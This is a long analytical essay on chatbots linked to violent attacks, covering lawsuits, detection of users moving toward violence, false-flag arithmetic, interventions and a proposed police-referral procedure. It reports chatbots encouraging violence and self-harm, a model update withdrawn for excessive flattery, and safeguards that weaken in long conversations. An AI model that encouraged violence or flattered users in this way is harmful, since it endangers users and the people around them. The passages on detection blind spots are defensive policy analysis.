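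The caution about single causes doesn't excuse the chatbot, though it is sometimes taken to. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's long history makes it unlikely that ChatGPT was the whole explanation, but that history could also have made her more susceptible to whatever ChatGPT wrote. The psychiatrist who treated Chail thought that loneliness and depression had made him more susceptible in the same way.

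### How the question reaches the courts

A court can decide most of these cases without ruling on whether a chatbot is a handler. Plaintiffs can argue that a defect in the product, or the provider's failure to warn anyone, helped cause the harm.

The widow of a man killed at Florida State has sued OpenAI for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Her lawyers argue that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots", but also that its conversations with the accused amounted to "co-conspiring", as Brown quotes the complaint. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because conspiring requires understanding the plan. The defect claim fits the published messages more easily, since it doesn't require showing that ChatGPT intended anything.

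The lawyers also argue that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that the police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the accused planned. It also denied having a legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him, Law360 reports. This defence could succeed even if ChatGPT's answers made the attack worse, because it concerns what OpenAI could foresee and what it owed to strangers. The widow has since argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a student wounded in the shooting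 brought a separate federal suit in August.

OpenAI will find it harder to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge case, because it had flagged and banned the attacker's first account eight months earlier. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that seven victims' families sued in April and that people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. The families accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of aiding and abetting the shooting and of failing to notify the police. Aiding and abetting generally requires knowledge of the wrong, so what staff understood in June 2025 will matter a good deal. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it reached its decision. It also says it didn't know about the second account until after the attack, which could mean that its knowledge didn't extend to the later conversations.

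OpenAI's lawyers want the California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The location could affect how a court treats causation. In California, a defendant's negligence must have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. It needn't be the only factor, so an attacker's other problems don't automatically defeat the claim. But California courts generally don't count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the counterfactual questions still matter. Courts in Florida and British Columbia apply their own tests.

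OpenAI's defense in a case about a 16-year-old who killed himself shows how it might argue causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His earlier suicidal thoughts help to show that the danger came before the chatbot, but they don't show that the chatbot made no difference. Other replies could have done harm even though the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help.

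The rulings so far have not decided causation. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss, on First Amendment grounds, claims against the company behind Character.ai (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). That case also concerned a suicide, and the ruling came before any trial of the facts. In February 2026, a California judge ordered that a group of suits against OpenAI be coordinated, including one over the killing of Stein-Erik Soelberg's mother (Murphy, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

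Two months later, another judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit over the Soelberg deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The decision was procedural, but Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others in a way that caused the mother's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused her son's, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. A coder has the same reason to record encouragement of harm to others separately from encouragement of self-harm.

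Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has taken both civil and criminal action. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. A federal judge has sent that case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), and Uthmeier later tried to restrain the company's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The separate criminal investigation concerns whether ChatGPT gave advice on the Florida State attack to the person accused of it.

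A prosecutor would have to meet the strictest form of the intentional view, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. Without evidence that the chatbot had one, the prosecutor would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI did, but people there apparently didn't know about the conversations until after the shooting. In September, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Such a law might let a prosecutor rely on what the chatbot did, but legislators would still have to define what it means for a chatbot to commit a crime.

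## Detecting users who are moving towards an attack

Several of the lawsuits depend on what a provider should have noticed before an attack. Police faced much the same problem with Islamic State's recruits. They intercepted messages, followed known handlers' contacts, used undercover agents, took tips from relatives and friends, and assessed people who had already caused concern. Only some of these methods work when the attacker is getting advice from a chatbot.

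### Which police methods still work

Interception has worked against some human handlers but not others. In CTC Sentinel (2017), the political scientist John Mueller describes a group in India that Islamic State handlers coached for at least 17 months, until police used wiretaps to shut it down. In the Garland case, the FBI couldn't read the encrypted messages that one gunman had exchanged with a terrorist overseas. Encryption is seldom the obstacle with a chatbot. But Varga points out that intelligence agencies can't intercept these conversations with their traditional methods, so the police depend on what the provider hands over, voluntarily or under a court order.

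A wiretap starts with a suspect, but a provider looking for an unknown attacker has to scan every user. Because attackers are so rare, even a very accurate scan will flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones.

Undercover work relied on the recruit wanting company. Emanuel Lutchman, Munir Abdulkader and Mohamed Jalloh all accepted FBI sources as allies. An undercover source can't befriend someone who wants only a chatbot to talk to, unless he also looks for sympathisers in public. Abdulkader did, tweeting about his admiration for Islamic State nearly every day, and Mueller reports that these tweets brought him to the FBI's attention.

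It would be a bad idea for a provider to have the chatbot act as an undercover agent, drawing the user out by pretending to share his views. Sympathetic replies may make such a person more willing to act, and the FBI agent who encouraged Elton Simpson didn't prevent the shooting at Garland. Simply asking the user why he wants the information would reveal something useful without encouraging him.

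Tips from family and friends can expose a plotter guided by a chatbot almost as well as one guided by a human handler. Justin Sullivan's father called the police because his son had begun destroying Buddhas and other figurines, sometimes by pouring petrol on them. In New York, the FBI heard about Munther Saleh's circle from someone one of the plotters had talked to. Neither tip depended on there being a handler in Syria.

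Threat assessment is probably the method that carries over best to chatbots. As Mother Jones describes it, a team trained in mental health and law enforcement gathers information from many sources, because a relative, a teacher and a colleague may each have seen one worrying thing without knowing what the others saw. A chat log can be another source. Varga is less hopeful because the method relies on behaviour that other people can observe, and he thinks radicalisation through a chatbot produces none until very late.

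The known cases only partly support Varga. Jaswant Singh Chail hid his plan from nearly everyone but Sarai. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker was already known to the police and a hospital, and the Stewartville attacker's parents knew that he had talked of harming himself. People around the attackers often knew about their troubles but not about the chatbot. Varga still makes a good practical suggestion, which is that assessors should routinely ask which AI platforms a person uses, how often, and what they talk about there.

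### One handler led to many recruits

Following a known handler's contacts is the detection method that carries over least well to chatbots. Once the authorities knew that Junaid Hussain was recruiting attackers, anyone who wrote to him became worth checking, and contact with him helped alert the police to the plot by Usaamah Rahim and his two associates in New England. One exposed account could supply dozens of leads. Similarly, according to Lebanese officials, Lebanon's intelligence services were already monitoring the telephones of the brothers who planned to bomb an airliner from Sydney, because another brother had become an Islamic State commander.

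Arresting one attacker who used a chatbot doesn't help the police find the next one. Knowing that Chail talked to Sarai, his Replika companion, doesn't lead them to other suspects, because other Replika users had their own companions, had never heard of him and had no reason to share his aims.

A character that many users share, such as the Islamic State commander on Character.ai, would be an exception. The site could look at who talks to it, much as police looked at Hussain's contacts. But most of those users will be curious or joking, which was less often true of people who sought out Hussain.

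The provider has users' conversations to search in place of a network, whereas no police force ever held every message that every handler sent. After an attack, the provider can study the attacker's log and search other users' conversations for the same pattern, including those of people with no link to him.

A provider that holds conversations may not search them for the right warning signs. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators used to look for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company therefore missed how common disturbing conversations had become.

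### Whom attackers tell

Detection has always relied heavily on leakage. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone attackers, including some who never carried out an attack. Other people generally knew beforehand about the grievance, the extremist views or the intention to use violence. In 64 percent of cases, family or friends knew of that intention.

Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, examined 55 cases more closely and found lower figures for intent. Although 86 percent of the attackers had told others about their extremist convictions, only a third had expressed a wish to carry out some unspecified attack, and 26 percent had revealed a specific plan, such as killing a particular person. Since 43 of the 55 cases came from the earlier dataset, the gap probably has more to do with how the studies counted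 than with differences between the attackers. Gill and colleagues counted what friends and family knew, however they had learned it, whereas Schuurman and colleagues counted what the attacker had communicated.

Both sets of figures may be somewhat high. Schuurman and colleagues chose the cases with the most information about preparation, and attackers who talk a lot leave more information behind. Still, the British defence institute RUSI (2016) also found that the 120 European lone attackers in a separate database had often announced what they meant to do.

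Most of this talk took place in person. When attackers in the 2018 study revealed a specific plan, they did so offline in 71 percent of cases. Gill (2024), in *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet*, reports that 68.9 percent of those who leaked did so verbally and 17.6 percent on social media. Friends were the recipients in 36.5 percent of cases and family in 14.9 percent.

Telling someone about a planned attack often made no difference. In Gill's figures, nobody took any further action in 37.8 percent of cases, and in 9.5 percent the person who was told helped with the plan. A report led to an arrest that stopped the attack in only 17.6 percent. In another 13.6 percent, the police knew but took no further action or failed to prevent the attack.

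The friends who did nothing before an attack had not heard anything very unusual. In *The Base Rate Study*, a survey of the general population published in 2020, 23.3 percent of people had been aware of someone else's grievances and 22.6 percent of someone's extremist ideology, while 7.8 percent had witnessed a direct threat. Almost none of the people they had in mind can have gone on to commit a terrorist attack.

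The attackers who leak least about their plans may also be the worst. Schuurman and colleagues give the examples of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber. Both were unusually careful about secrecy. Only 26 percent of the 55 attackers took any steps to keep their plot secret, and only 6 percent protected their data.

### Whether confiding in a chatbot replaces telling people

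Leakage normally means telling another person, so a confession to a chatbot becomes leakage only when somebody at the provider reads it. Mother Jones says chatbots expand the scope of leakage, because in long conversations people share violent thoughts that they might never have posted anywhere. However, usually only the provider can see a chat, whereas the public can notice and report a threatening post on social media.

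Attackers' confessions to chatbots make detection easier if they add to what attackers tell their friends, but harder if they replace it, at least when nobody at the provider is looking. No study has measured which is happening. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* covers the United States from 1966 to 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. It found no significant difference in how often attackers leaked their intent before and after 1999, although the internet changed much about how people communicate over that period. That is mildly reassuring, but chatbots may have a different effect because they reply as a confidant would, which websites don't.

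Chail is the best example of a chatbot replacing leakage to other people, but the reasons people leak suggest that they will still tell other humans. Schuurman and colleagues mention inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy. A careless person will probably be careless with friends too, and telling a chatbot doesn't bring infamy. Someone who wants to frighten an enemy or find an accomplice also has to tell a person. A chatbot seems most likely to replace conversations in which someone seeks comfort or approval, which unfortunately are also the ones in which a good friend has the best chance of changing his mind.

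Threat assessors could settle some of this by recording chatbot use in every case, as Varga suggests, and comparing how often users and non-users had told another person. They would have to allow for age and isolation, since lonely people may use chatbots more and have fewer friends to tell.

### Which warning behaviours show in text

Threat assessors already have checklists, and one of the best known is the TRAP-18, the subject of *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*. It lists ten longer-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a history of violence, and eight warning behaviours that suggest an attack may be near. Assessors use it to organise their judgement about which cases are most urgent, rather than relying on a total score to decide.

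Most of the eight warning behaviours can leave some trace in a chat log.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning | What a log might show |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | Practical questions about a real place, date or weapon |
| Fixation | Growing preoccupation with a person or cause | Every conversation returns to the same grievance |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a soldier, or as the heir of earlier attackers | The user calls himself an assassin or compares himself with a past killer |
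| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, to test oneself | Usually nothing, unless the user describes it |
| Energy burst | A sharp rise in activity related to the target | More sessions on more practical subjects in fewer days |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about the intention | The user mentions having told someone, or tells the chatbot |
| Last resort | A belief that violence is necessary and time is short | Deadlines, farewells, remarks that nothing else is left |
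| Direct threat | A threat to the target or the police | A request for help in writing one |

Chail showed identification on 5 December, when he told Sarai he was an assassin. In the published Florida State excerpts, pathway and energy burst are easiest to see in the practical questions the accused asked on the final day. His earlier questions about Timothy McVeigh might have been identification or just curiosity.

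Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, applied the list to the man who carried out the deadliest antisemitic attack in American history. They found 13 of the 18 indicators (72 percent), including pathway, identification, last resort and energy burst. But they already knew about the attack. An assessor who has less information and doesn't know whether a person will attack will find the same signs much harder to recognize.

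A provider should rely mainly on the warning behaviours and be very wary of the longer-term characteristics. *The Base Rate Study* found that lone attackers were more likely than other people to be unemployed and to have criminal convictions, military experience or a diagnosed mental disorder. But these traits also describe millions of harmless people, and Gill and colleagues found no uniform profile of a lone attacker.

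Chat logs also leave out a lot. A threat assessment team can ask whether the person has a gun at home, or whether his sister has noticed anything. But someone at a provider who reads that a user wants to "make them all pay" has only the rest of the log to judge by.

### From an automated flag to a human reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's automated systems for scanning what users write and do. Some are classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "not a threat". Others are reasoning models, which can assess longer passages. The systems also use blocklists to search for particular items, and hash-matching to compare files with digital fingerprints of known harmful material.

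When a system flags an account or conversation, trained staff read the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. A small number of cases then go to investigators, who judge the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

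This is closer to threat assessment than the process OpenAI described in August 2025. *Helping people when they need it most* mentioned specialised pipelines for users who were planning to harm others and "a small team" trained on the company's usage policies. Reviewers trained to spot policy violations may not recognise a user who is at risk of attacking someone, because many users break rules about violent content for fun, and an attacker may not break any until the day of the attack.

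Each stage can fail separately. The automated flag worked for the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, which reached human reviewers, but OpenAI then missed the second account. In the Florida State case, nothing published shows whether a system had flagged the account before the shooting.

### Judging a message and judging a trajectory

A hypothetical user complains in June that the head of his department has ruined his career. In August he asks about a man who attacked a former workplace. In September he asks how to buy a gun, and in October he asks when his old office is busiest. A classifier that reads one message at a time would probably pass all four, and that would usually be right, because thousands of people send messages like each of these for ordinary reasons. Read together, the messages suggest that he may be planning an attack.

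The four messages match what *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* found in non-public data on British lone attackers. The vast majority had shown a grievance, a growing intention to act, growing capability and planning for an attack. Varga wants providers to look for similar signs across sessions, such as deepening fixation, a grievance that narrows towards one target, language that rehearses violence, and practical research.

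Real cases are less orderly than the invented one. Schuurman and colleagues found that attackers usually began to leak their convictions before their intentions, and that most preparation came later still. But many seem to have started gathering the means of violence before they had thought much about a particular attack. A detector that required the steps to occur in order would miss these people, so it makes more sense to check which elements are present and whether they concern the same target.

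Context can also clear people. A message about poisoning a duke looks alarming until a reviewer sees the previous eleven chapters.

In a year of conversation and 13,000 messages, a harmless person may complain about his boss, ask about a terrorist and wonder how a rifle works. These messages mean little unless they are connected. Researchers have also not established a clear threshold to watch for. Pantucci and colleagues note that two prominent studies of lone attackers linked major personal events to the move towards terrorism, but neither identified a specific activity that marks the start of an operational phase.

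Providers have begun to address this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about worrying things a user wrote, so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of safe replies in cases of potential harm to others rose by 16 percent within long conversations, and by 52 percent in tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

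Those percentages are hard to interpret without a starting point, since a 52 percent improvement could mean going from 20 safe replies in a hundred to 30, or from 60 to 91. They measure the chatbot's replies, and a chatbot can reply safely without anyone learning that the user is dangerous. OpenAI presents the summaries as an aid to the model and doesn't describe human reviewers using them.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless user as a possible threat until the note expires. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, which protects users' privacy but makes it harder for the system to detect slow changes. The activities that Schuurman and colleagues studied generally began months or even years before the attack.

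Trajectories are also harder to judge because the safeguards that build on them matter most in long or repeated conversations, where they may be weaker. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI has admitted that its safety features may weaken in this way and are more reliable in short conversations.

A slow build-up can also end suddenly. In 44 percent of the cases in the 2018 study, a clear trigger event came before the attacker started planning. A provider that recalculated each user's risk once a week would have been too late on the final morning at Florida State. Silence doesn't help a provider tell who is about to attack either, because users also stop writing for ordinary reasons such as a holiday. Some groups go quiet once they have finished preparing, but 47 percent of the lone attackers studied showed no sign of such a lull, and there was no usable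 data on the rest.

### Why most flags are false

Attackers are so rare that even an excellent detector will mostly flag people who are not attackers. The figures in the following example are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear, and nobody knows the true values.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1 in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is preparing an attack. If an automated system flags 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else, it would flag 108 people who are preparing an attack and about 120,000 who aren't. Roughly 1 in 1,100 flagged users would be preparing an attack.

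Human reviewers then read every flagged conversation. Suppose they keep 80 percent of the real cases and only 1 percent of the false ones.

| Stage | Preparing an attack | Not preparing one | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the automated flag | 108 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 86 | 1,200 | 1 in 15 |

Even after the reviewers discard 99 percent of the false alarms, 14 of every 15 people left on their list aren't planning an attack. Together, the system and the reviewers also miss 34 of the 120 people who are.

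The share of real cases among those that survive review depends mostly on the false alarm rate. If the automated system wrongly flagged 0.001 percent of harmless users instead of 0.01 percent, it would produce 12,000 false flags, and 120 would survive review. About two in five of the remaining cases would then be real. Catching every attacker at the original false alarm rate would raise the share only from 6.7 to 7.4 percent, though it would also add ten attackers to the list.

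One way to reduce false alarms is to require two signs. Schuurman and colleagues recommend looking for both intent and capability, since many people make threats but few acquire the means to act on them. Suppose there is one test for each sign, and each test catches 95 percent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If the tests' errors were unrelated, requiring both signs would catch about 90 percent of attackers and wrongly flag 0.01 percent of other users, which are the rates in the example.

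In practice, the two tests' false alarms would be correlated. A crime writer or a gun collector with a temper might set off both, so the combined false alarm rate would be higher than 0.01 percent. The second test would also miss an attacker who already had a weapon and never asked about one. In the 2018 study, only 47 percent of firearms had been acquired specifically for the attack.

The workload also depends on the period covered, which the example doesn't specify. Spending 20 minutes on each of 120,000 flags would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 people working full time for a year. If the system produced that many false flags every month, reviewing them would take more than 260 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" of people who could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages.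 A team in that position has to raise the threshold for flagging or read each flag less carefully, and either would lower the share of attackers it catches.

A source with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety work told Mother Jones that flagged accounts are a tiny fraction of all activity. That is surely true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, since the system in the example also flags only 1 user in 10,000.

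OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, compared with the roughly 1,290 cases that remain after review in the example. The two figures are fairly close, but that isn't evidence that the example's assumptions are right. OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether 200 is many or few. It would be more useful to know how many accounts the system flagged, how many of those remained after review, and how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

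Even the last of those numbers would be hard to establish. If police visit a man and he never attacks anyone, he may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have stopped him.

### What a provider cannot see

The 90 percent in the example applies only to conversations that the system scans, and some conversations lie outside it.

Business accounts are one such gap. According to Mother Jones, more than 9 million people used ChatGPT through paid company plans, whose terms largely keep the provider from seeing their conversations. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but companies buy the plans partly because they expect privacy, and an industry source called them "often just a total blind spot". One practitioner described workplace threat cases to the magazine in which the chatbot use was discovered only because investigations were already under way. It isn't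 clear whether these people used work accounts. If they did, their employers may have been better placed than the provider to look, but the practitioner thought most companies didn't know to do so.

Models that run on the user's own computer are another gap in detection, and people who care about secrecy are the most likely to choose them. Few attackers may do so, judging by the 6 percent of lone attackers who protected their data, but that figure comes mostly from cases before 2011, and people also run models locally for reasons other than secrecy. The gap may therefore hide a small number of attackers who are more dangerous than average. Older detection methods still apply to these attackers, since their neighbours may notice what they are doing and they may need to buy materials.

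Finally, a person can use several providers. The invented user with the grudge might complain to a companion app, ask one general chatbot about the earlier attacker and ask another about guns. Each company would have only a harmless-looking fragment, so even a perfect trajectory detector at any one of them would miss the pattern. He may not be trying to hide anything, since many people use one app for company and another for practical questions. Only an investigator who already suspected him would have a reason to combine the logs.

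## Choosing an intervention and deciding when to tell the police

A reviewer who thinks a user may be moving towards an attack has to decide how to respond. Counterterrorism agencies disrupted handled plots by killing or arresting the handler, running stings and sometimes offering the recruit a way out. A provider has rough equivalents of most of these methods, and it can also close the user's account or report him to the police.

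### Changing or withdrawing the model

Killing or arresting a handler removed somebody who wanted attacks and would have kept looking for recruits. Dass cites the deaths of handlers as one reason the number of plots directed online fell after 2016. But lesser-known sympathisers carried on the work, and Awlaki kept much of his audience after a drone strike killed him.

There is no human handler to arrest, but the provider can retrain the model, add filters or return to an earlier version. These changes reach every user, including those no detector has flagged. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

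A new version can also be worse than the old one. In *DelusionEval*, one of Google's smaller models supported violence more often than the version it replaced. And a provider can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Withdrawing a model can create a grievance. Alex Taylor believed that OpenAI had murdered his ChatGPT companion, and one user in Moore and colleagues' logs wanted to kill people at an AI company for much the same reason. A provider that retires a companion overnight may give a few very unwell users a motive to attack its staff. Advance notice would probably help, but a provider can hardly give months of notice if the model is encouraging violence now.

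### Closing the account

A ban stops the chatbot's help at once. OpenAI also tries to close the user's other accounts and prevent them from opening new ones. Users can appeal, which matters because many flags are false.

A banned user still has the grievance and can usually find another chatbot. A threat assessor with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often "work around an account ban and keep going". In one recent case, the assessor said, a banned user got back in, used a chatbot to write threatening material quickly, and sent it to the victims from at least ten email accounts.

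A banned user also learns that somebody has noticed him, and the provider can no longer see what he does next. A source in Canadian law enforcement thought that the Tumbler Ridge ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." A ban is probably enough for a user who breaks the rules as a joke, but banning a possible attacker without a referral may be the worst choice, because nobody else knows to watch him once the provider can't.

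### Why providers should not run stings

In a sting, an undercover agent or informant plays along with a suspect until the police can arrest him. Stings worked well against plots guided by remote handlers. The FBI was able to arrest Emanuel Lutchman the day before his planned attack because all three of his supposed accomplices were working for the bureau.

A provider could instruct its chatbot to play along in the same way, but the provider couldn't arrest the user at the end. He might pick up a kitchen knife and leave the house between messages.

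A chatbot sting would also require the kind of replies that a provider is trying to eliminate. In the invented example of a scan, human review left 14 harmless people on the list for every real plotter, and a sting aimed at that list would encourage all of them towards violence. If one of the harmless people then attacked someone, his lawyers could fairly argue that the company had talked him into it. When the police already suspect a person, they can ask a court for his chats and leave the undercover work to trained officers.

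### Directing the user to human help

Exit programmes try to help people leave extremist movements, usually through mentors or counsellors who work with them for a long time. A chatbot can't replace that support, but it can refer the user to someone who might help. News reports in April 2026 described a New Zealand tool for redirecting users in this way.

Offering help is the easiest intervention to justify on weak evidence, because an unnecessary offer does very little harm to a user who poses no threat. It suits the many people who sound angry or desperate but have shown no plan.

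An offer of help can easily fail. ChatGPT suggested a counsellor to the accused in the Florida State case, and Google says that Gemini referred Jonathan Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. A phone number in the middle of a conversation is easy to ignore. Someone committed to a cause may also see no reason to call a crisis line, and the person who answers may be trained to handle suicide risk but not threats to others. A useful redirection tool therefore needs staff who are available at night and can talk to someone about wanting to kill.

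Telling a relative is a step between offering the user help and calling the police. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its system and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Relatives have exposed plots, as Justin Sullivan's father did. But an adult with something to hide won't name one, and the relative may be in danger. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother and brother first, and Stein-Erik Soelberg killed the mother he lived with. Before sending a notice, a reviewer should check whether the user's anger is directed at the person who would receive it.

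### OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of the future attacker, who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. The system flagged the account more than once, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

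After the attack, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. According to O'Leary (2026), reviewers considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether it warranted a referral. They found that it had broken the rules but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company. A spokesperson said that OpenAI has to weigh the risk of violence against privacy. According to Mother Jones, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company also wanted to avoid distressing people and their families by involving the police unnecessarily.

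The threshold was poorly suited to this purpose. A threat is credible if there is good reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack is close. The attack came eight months later. Unless she was already planning something for that summer, the danger wasn't imminent in any ordinary sense, and the reviewers could have applied the test correctly and still missed her. Lone attackers often begin preparing months or years ahead, so a rule that requires imminence excludes the warnings that leave the most time to act.

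An American threat assessment leader told Mother Jones about a broader problem. Organisations worry about a person, then think about the consequences of a wrongful report and "talk themselves out of it". By then, they have a written record of a concern they didn't act on.

The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system to detect banned users who returned, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after her name became public. That suggests the account contained something OpenAI could search for, though perhaps only her name. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI only deactivated the first account when it could have blocked her permanently, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

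On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI began contacting the RCMP two days later. The Wall Street Journal soon revealed the staff debate, Canadian ministers called the company to a meeting, and O'Leary sent the letter on 26 February. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### The revised criteria

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible". A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

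OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, more local crisis resources, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. The Logic reported that Solomon still wanted more detail.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining these criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so some of the work probably came before the shooting, while the banned account was still in the company's records. The letter doesn't mention reviewing old cases again. When a provider loosens its criteria, it should apply the new ones to the cases it recently decided not to refer. That list should be manageable, because human reviewers have already read every case on it.

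### What a referral could have achieved

The local police already knew the attacker. They had gone to her home after the fire in 2023 and had once taken guns from the house and returned them. OpenAI did not know this history, but a referral would have told the police that she was also writing about mass killing.

Officers could have visited her, asked about guns, talked to her family and doctors, and sought a court order for the rest of the log. Because of the earlier visit and the guns, they would probably have done at least some of this.

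No one knows whether telling the police would have prevented the attack. The violent scenarios might not have justified an arrest, and the guns she used weren't the ones the police had returned, so searching the home in June might not have been enough. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that police have often failed to react properly to reports.

A threat assessment team that kept in touch with her through the autumn would probably have had the best chance of preventing the deaths. It might have noticed a change that a single visit in June would have missed, and OpenAI would have had more reason to look for a second account. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI could have given other people a chance to prevent the deaths. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, went further than that evidence when he said that from the outside OpenAI seemed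 to have had the opportunity to prevent them.

### A procedure for referrals

A better procedure would assess a case's seriousness and urgency separately. The provider should use seriousness to decide whether to make a referral, and urgency to decide how quickly to make it and to whom. The times in the table are suggestions.

| What the reviewer finds | What the provider does | When |
|---|---|---|
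| Anger or a worrying subject, but no sign of intent | Makes sure the chatbot responds safely and offers human help | During the conversation |
| Possible intent, or preparations with an unclear purpose | Has a trained assessor read more of the log | The same day |
| Apparent intent with a target, a means or preparations, but no sign that an attack is near | Refers the case to a police threat assessment team | Within two days |
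| Apparent intent and signs that an attack may be hours or days away | Calls the police where the user is | Immediately |

The Tumbler Ridge account probably belonged in the third row, if the magazine is right that its user had asked about mass killing in a real mall. The accused at Florida State would have reached the fourth row on the morning of the shooting, when he asked about a number of victims at his own university and then about its student union and guns. A human reviewer would have had at most a few hours before the shooting.

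The assessor looks for intent, capability, a real target and any change over time, as well as innocent explanations such as writing a novel or planning a hunting trip. If the user doesn't mention a weapon in the log, that is weak evidence that he doesn't have one, since he may have had no reason to mention it.

Two people trained in threat assessment should make the decision, and at least one should be on duty at any hour. Executives responsible for growth or publicity shouldn't be able to overrule them informally. A manager who rejects a recommendation to refer a case to the police should write down why, and an outside expert should review the case within days. Under such a rule, someone with nothing to lose from a referral would have reviewed the disagreement at OpenAI in June 2025.

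A provider's report should go to the police force that covers the user's home, or to a national contact if the provider knows only the country. A mental health crisis team is a better choice for a suicidal person who threatens nobody else. In countries where the police persecute dissidents, a reviewer has to consider whether a report would put the user in more danger than he poses to others.

**What to send.** Police need the worrying messages in the user's own words, enough of the surrounding conversation to understand them, and whatever the provider knows about who and where he is. They also need any messages that suggest he is harmless. A model-written summary isn't a safe substitute, because OpenAI's own safety summaries have contained factual errors. The provider should keep the rest of the log and release it if a court orders it to.

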